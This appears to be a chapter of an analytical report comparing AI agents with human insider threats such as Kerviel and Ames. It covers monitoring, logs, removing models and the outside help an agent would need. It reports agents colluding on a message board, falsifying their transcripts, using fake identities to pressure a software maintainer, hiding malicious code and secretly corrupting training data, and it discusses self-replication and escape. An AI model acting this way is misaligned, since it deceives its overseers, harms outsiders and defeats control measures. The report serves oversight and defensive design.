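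More capable models may be harder to pair with an independent checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A developer would therefore need to remeasure the correlation between their errors whenever it updated the model or its checker, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends.

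The information a checker receives also matters. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent that tests another agent's code can pick up the other agent's misunderstanding by reading its code or reasoning. It is still unclear whether keeping the two agents apart is enough or whether they also need to be different models. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that a reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. Société Générale's control staff had a similar problem when they relied on Kerviel to explain his own trades. A developer can reduce this problem by giving the checker the original requirements and withholding the first agent's account of its work.

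All these experiments measured honest mistakes. The best evidence on misconduct comes from the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the improvised message board within a few hours of its first message. Some agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing the test, and ran risky experiments to help the others. Human conspirators seldom find each other so quickly or make such sacrifices for strangers.

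But agents built on the same few models did not all behave alike. The inquiry's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes an agent that judged the attack malicious and decided not to take part. Its refusal did not stop the attack, but it suggests that misconduct is not perfectly correlated across such agents. Copies still raise the danger wherever a developer treats one copy as an independent check on another.

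### Speed and the burden of concealment

Kerviel had to work hard to conceal his trading, even though his assistant entered some of the false trades. He used 947 fictitious trades to hide his market risk. An agent that made one false entry every ten seconds could enter that many in under three hours.

An agent that does damage a hundred times as fast as a person must be caught in a hundredth of the time to keep the harm the same, if harm equals rate multiplied by time. A monthly comparison of accounts, like the one between Société Générale and its subsidiary ClickOptions, would be almost useless against such an agent.

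But a developer can record everything an agent does. Société Générale's inspectors had e-mails and recorded phone calls, but didn't review them for the whole period for everyone involved. A complete log of an agent's commands would spare investigators much of that work, and a monitor could check each command before it ran.

A log is useful only if the agent can't alter it and someone examines it in time. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack made their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found only small falsifications of this kind, but a more capable agent might hide something important.

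A British case shows the difference live monitoring could make. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in July 2026 with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. These actions began on 25 July, but a general security monitor did not detect suspicious traffic until 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI now plans to monitor such tests while they run and block forbidden actions.

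Speed makes an agent more dangerous than a person when people check its work afterwards. An automatic check before each action removes much of that advantage, provided the check recognises harmful actions.

### Memory and successors

Ames spied for almost nine years and could use what he had learned in one post when he moved to the next. Many agents work in short sessions and keep no memory of earlier ones, which should make long frauds harder for them. An agent that forgot a false entry could not keep covering it up, and might even report the discrepancy as an error in a later session.

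Agents can get around this limit by leaving information where later agents will find it. In AISI's exercise, one agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and followed those instructions. At OpenAI, the agent that started the message board shared its research on cheating with an agent that later became its designated successor.

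A developer can delete such notes or read them as evidence, which it cannot do with a person's memory. But it has to find them first, and some may be on websites it does not control. Short sessions lower the risk most when the developer also clears the files, accounts and credentials that agents leave behind. An agent with a permanent memory and a lasting job would be more like Ames in this respect.

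Each new session also starts with the same model. When a bank dismisses a dishonest trader, it hires a different person, who will probably be honest. If an agent misbehaved because of something in its training, a new session may do the same in the same situation.

### Removing an agent

A large bank can dismiss one trader and keep trading, but a developer that withdraws a model stops every agent running on it, including those doing useful work, and any project that depends on their results. The disruption of removing an insider can make managers wait, as it did in San Francisco with Terry Childs. A company whose agents write most of its code would have a stronger reason to explain away a warning.

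The technical part of removing an AI agent can be much quicker than removing a person. AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models as soon as it declared an incident. It did not need to gather evidence for a dismissal, as the CIA and FBI did with Ames, or persuade anyone to give up a password. AISI could also stop more easily than a developer could, because delaying a test disrupts its work less than halting engineering would disrupt a developer's.

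Stopping one agent doesn't always stop the work it has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them. To stop these agents, the developer needs a list of every agent that another agent has started and the ability to withdraw permissions in the middle of a task. A system that checks permissions only at the start would let an orphaned agent finish its task.

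Copies also help the developer, because if one copy of a model commits sabotage, the developer can reproduce the situation, test other copies and retrain the model they all use. Société Générale, by contrast, learned nothing about whether its other traders were honest by dismissing Kerviel. A developer can use a single incident to prevent many others, but only if it notices the incident and can do without the model while it investigates.

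A developer can make an AI agent easier to remove by keeping an older model ready to take over and keeping people who still know how to do essential work themselves. It would have to rehearse the change, unlike San Francisco, which never tested the passwords in Childs's sealed envelope.

### What an agent would need from outside

Ames needed the KGB, Snowden needed journalists, and the two traders needed exchanges and a constant supply of money. Only Childs needed no outside help, because the harm he did was to keep control of a system he already ran.

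An agent's need for outside help likewise depends on the kind of harm:

| What the agent does | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|
| Corrupts a new model's training data or safety tests | Nothing |
| Runs hidden copies on the developer's computers | Nothing, as long as nobody finds them |
| Reveals a secret training method | Someone able to use it |
| Copies model weights out of the company | Computers able to run the model, and a way to pay for or steal their use |
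| Helps to make a biological weapon | People, materials and a laboratory |

The need for outside help would probably limit the last three. An agent has no bank account or legal identity of its own, and large models need expensive chips. Somebody has to supply these things, and may refuse or report the request. Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous insiders have a capable outside actor behind them, which also suggests that an agent acting alone would achieve less.

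The most serious sequence in AISI's exercise supports this. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

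The need for outside help may still be a weak limit, because people can help an agent cause harm without knowing it. The exchanges that dealt with Leeson and Kerviel thought they were doing ordinary business. An agent can also steal access instead of asking for it, as the agents that used exposed Hugging Face credentials did. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If an agent can approach thousands of people, it needs only one of them to be careless.

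Other agents can also supply some of the help. On the message board at OpenAI, agents divided up work that none of them could have completed alone. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Air and colleagues, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, as evidence that models may be able to spread without a human partner. An agent can copy itself to a poorly defended machine more easily than it can pay for the computers needed to run a leading model for months, so a small escape would not prove that a large one was possible. But a thief or a hostile state might provide those computers, much as the KGB paid Ames.

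The need for outside help offers no protection against sabotage inside the developer. In Anthropic's simulation of an AI company, the Gemini agent that secretly replaced training data with zeros needed only the permissions that came with its job. Nobody outside the company would have seen the change or had a chance to refuse it. A developer whose training data had been corrupted could not expect outsiders to raise the alarm, as happened when Hugging Face noticed a break-in and Eurex questioned Kerviel's trades.
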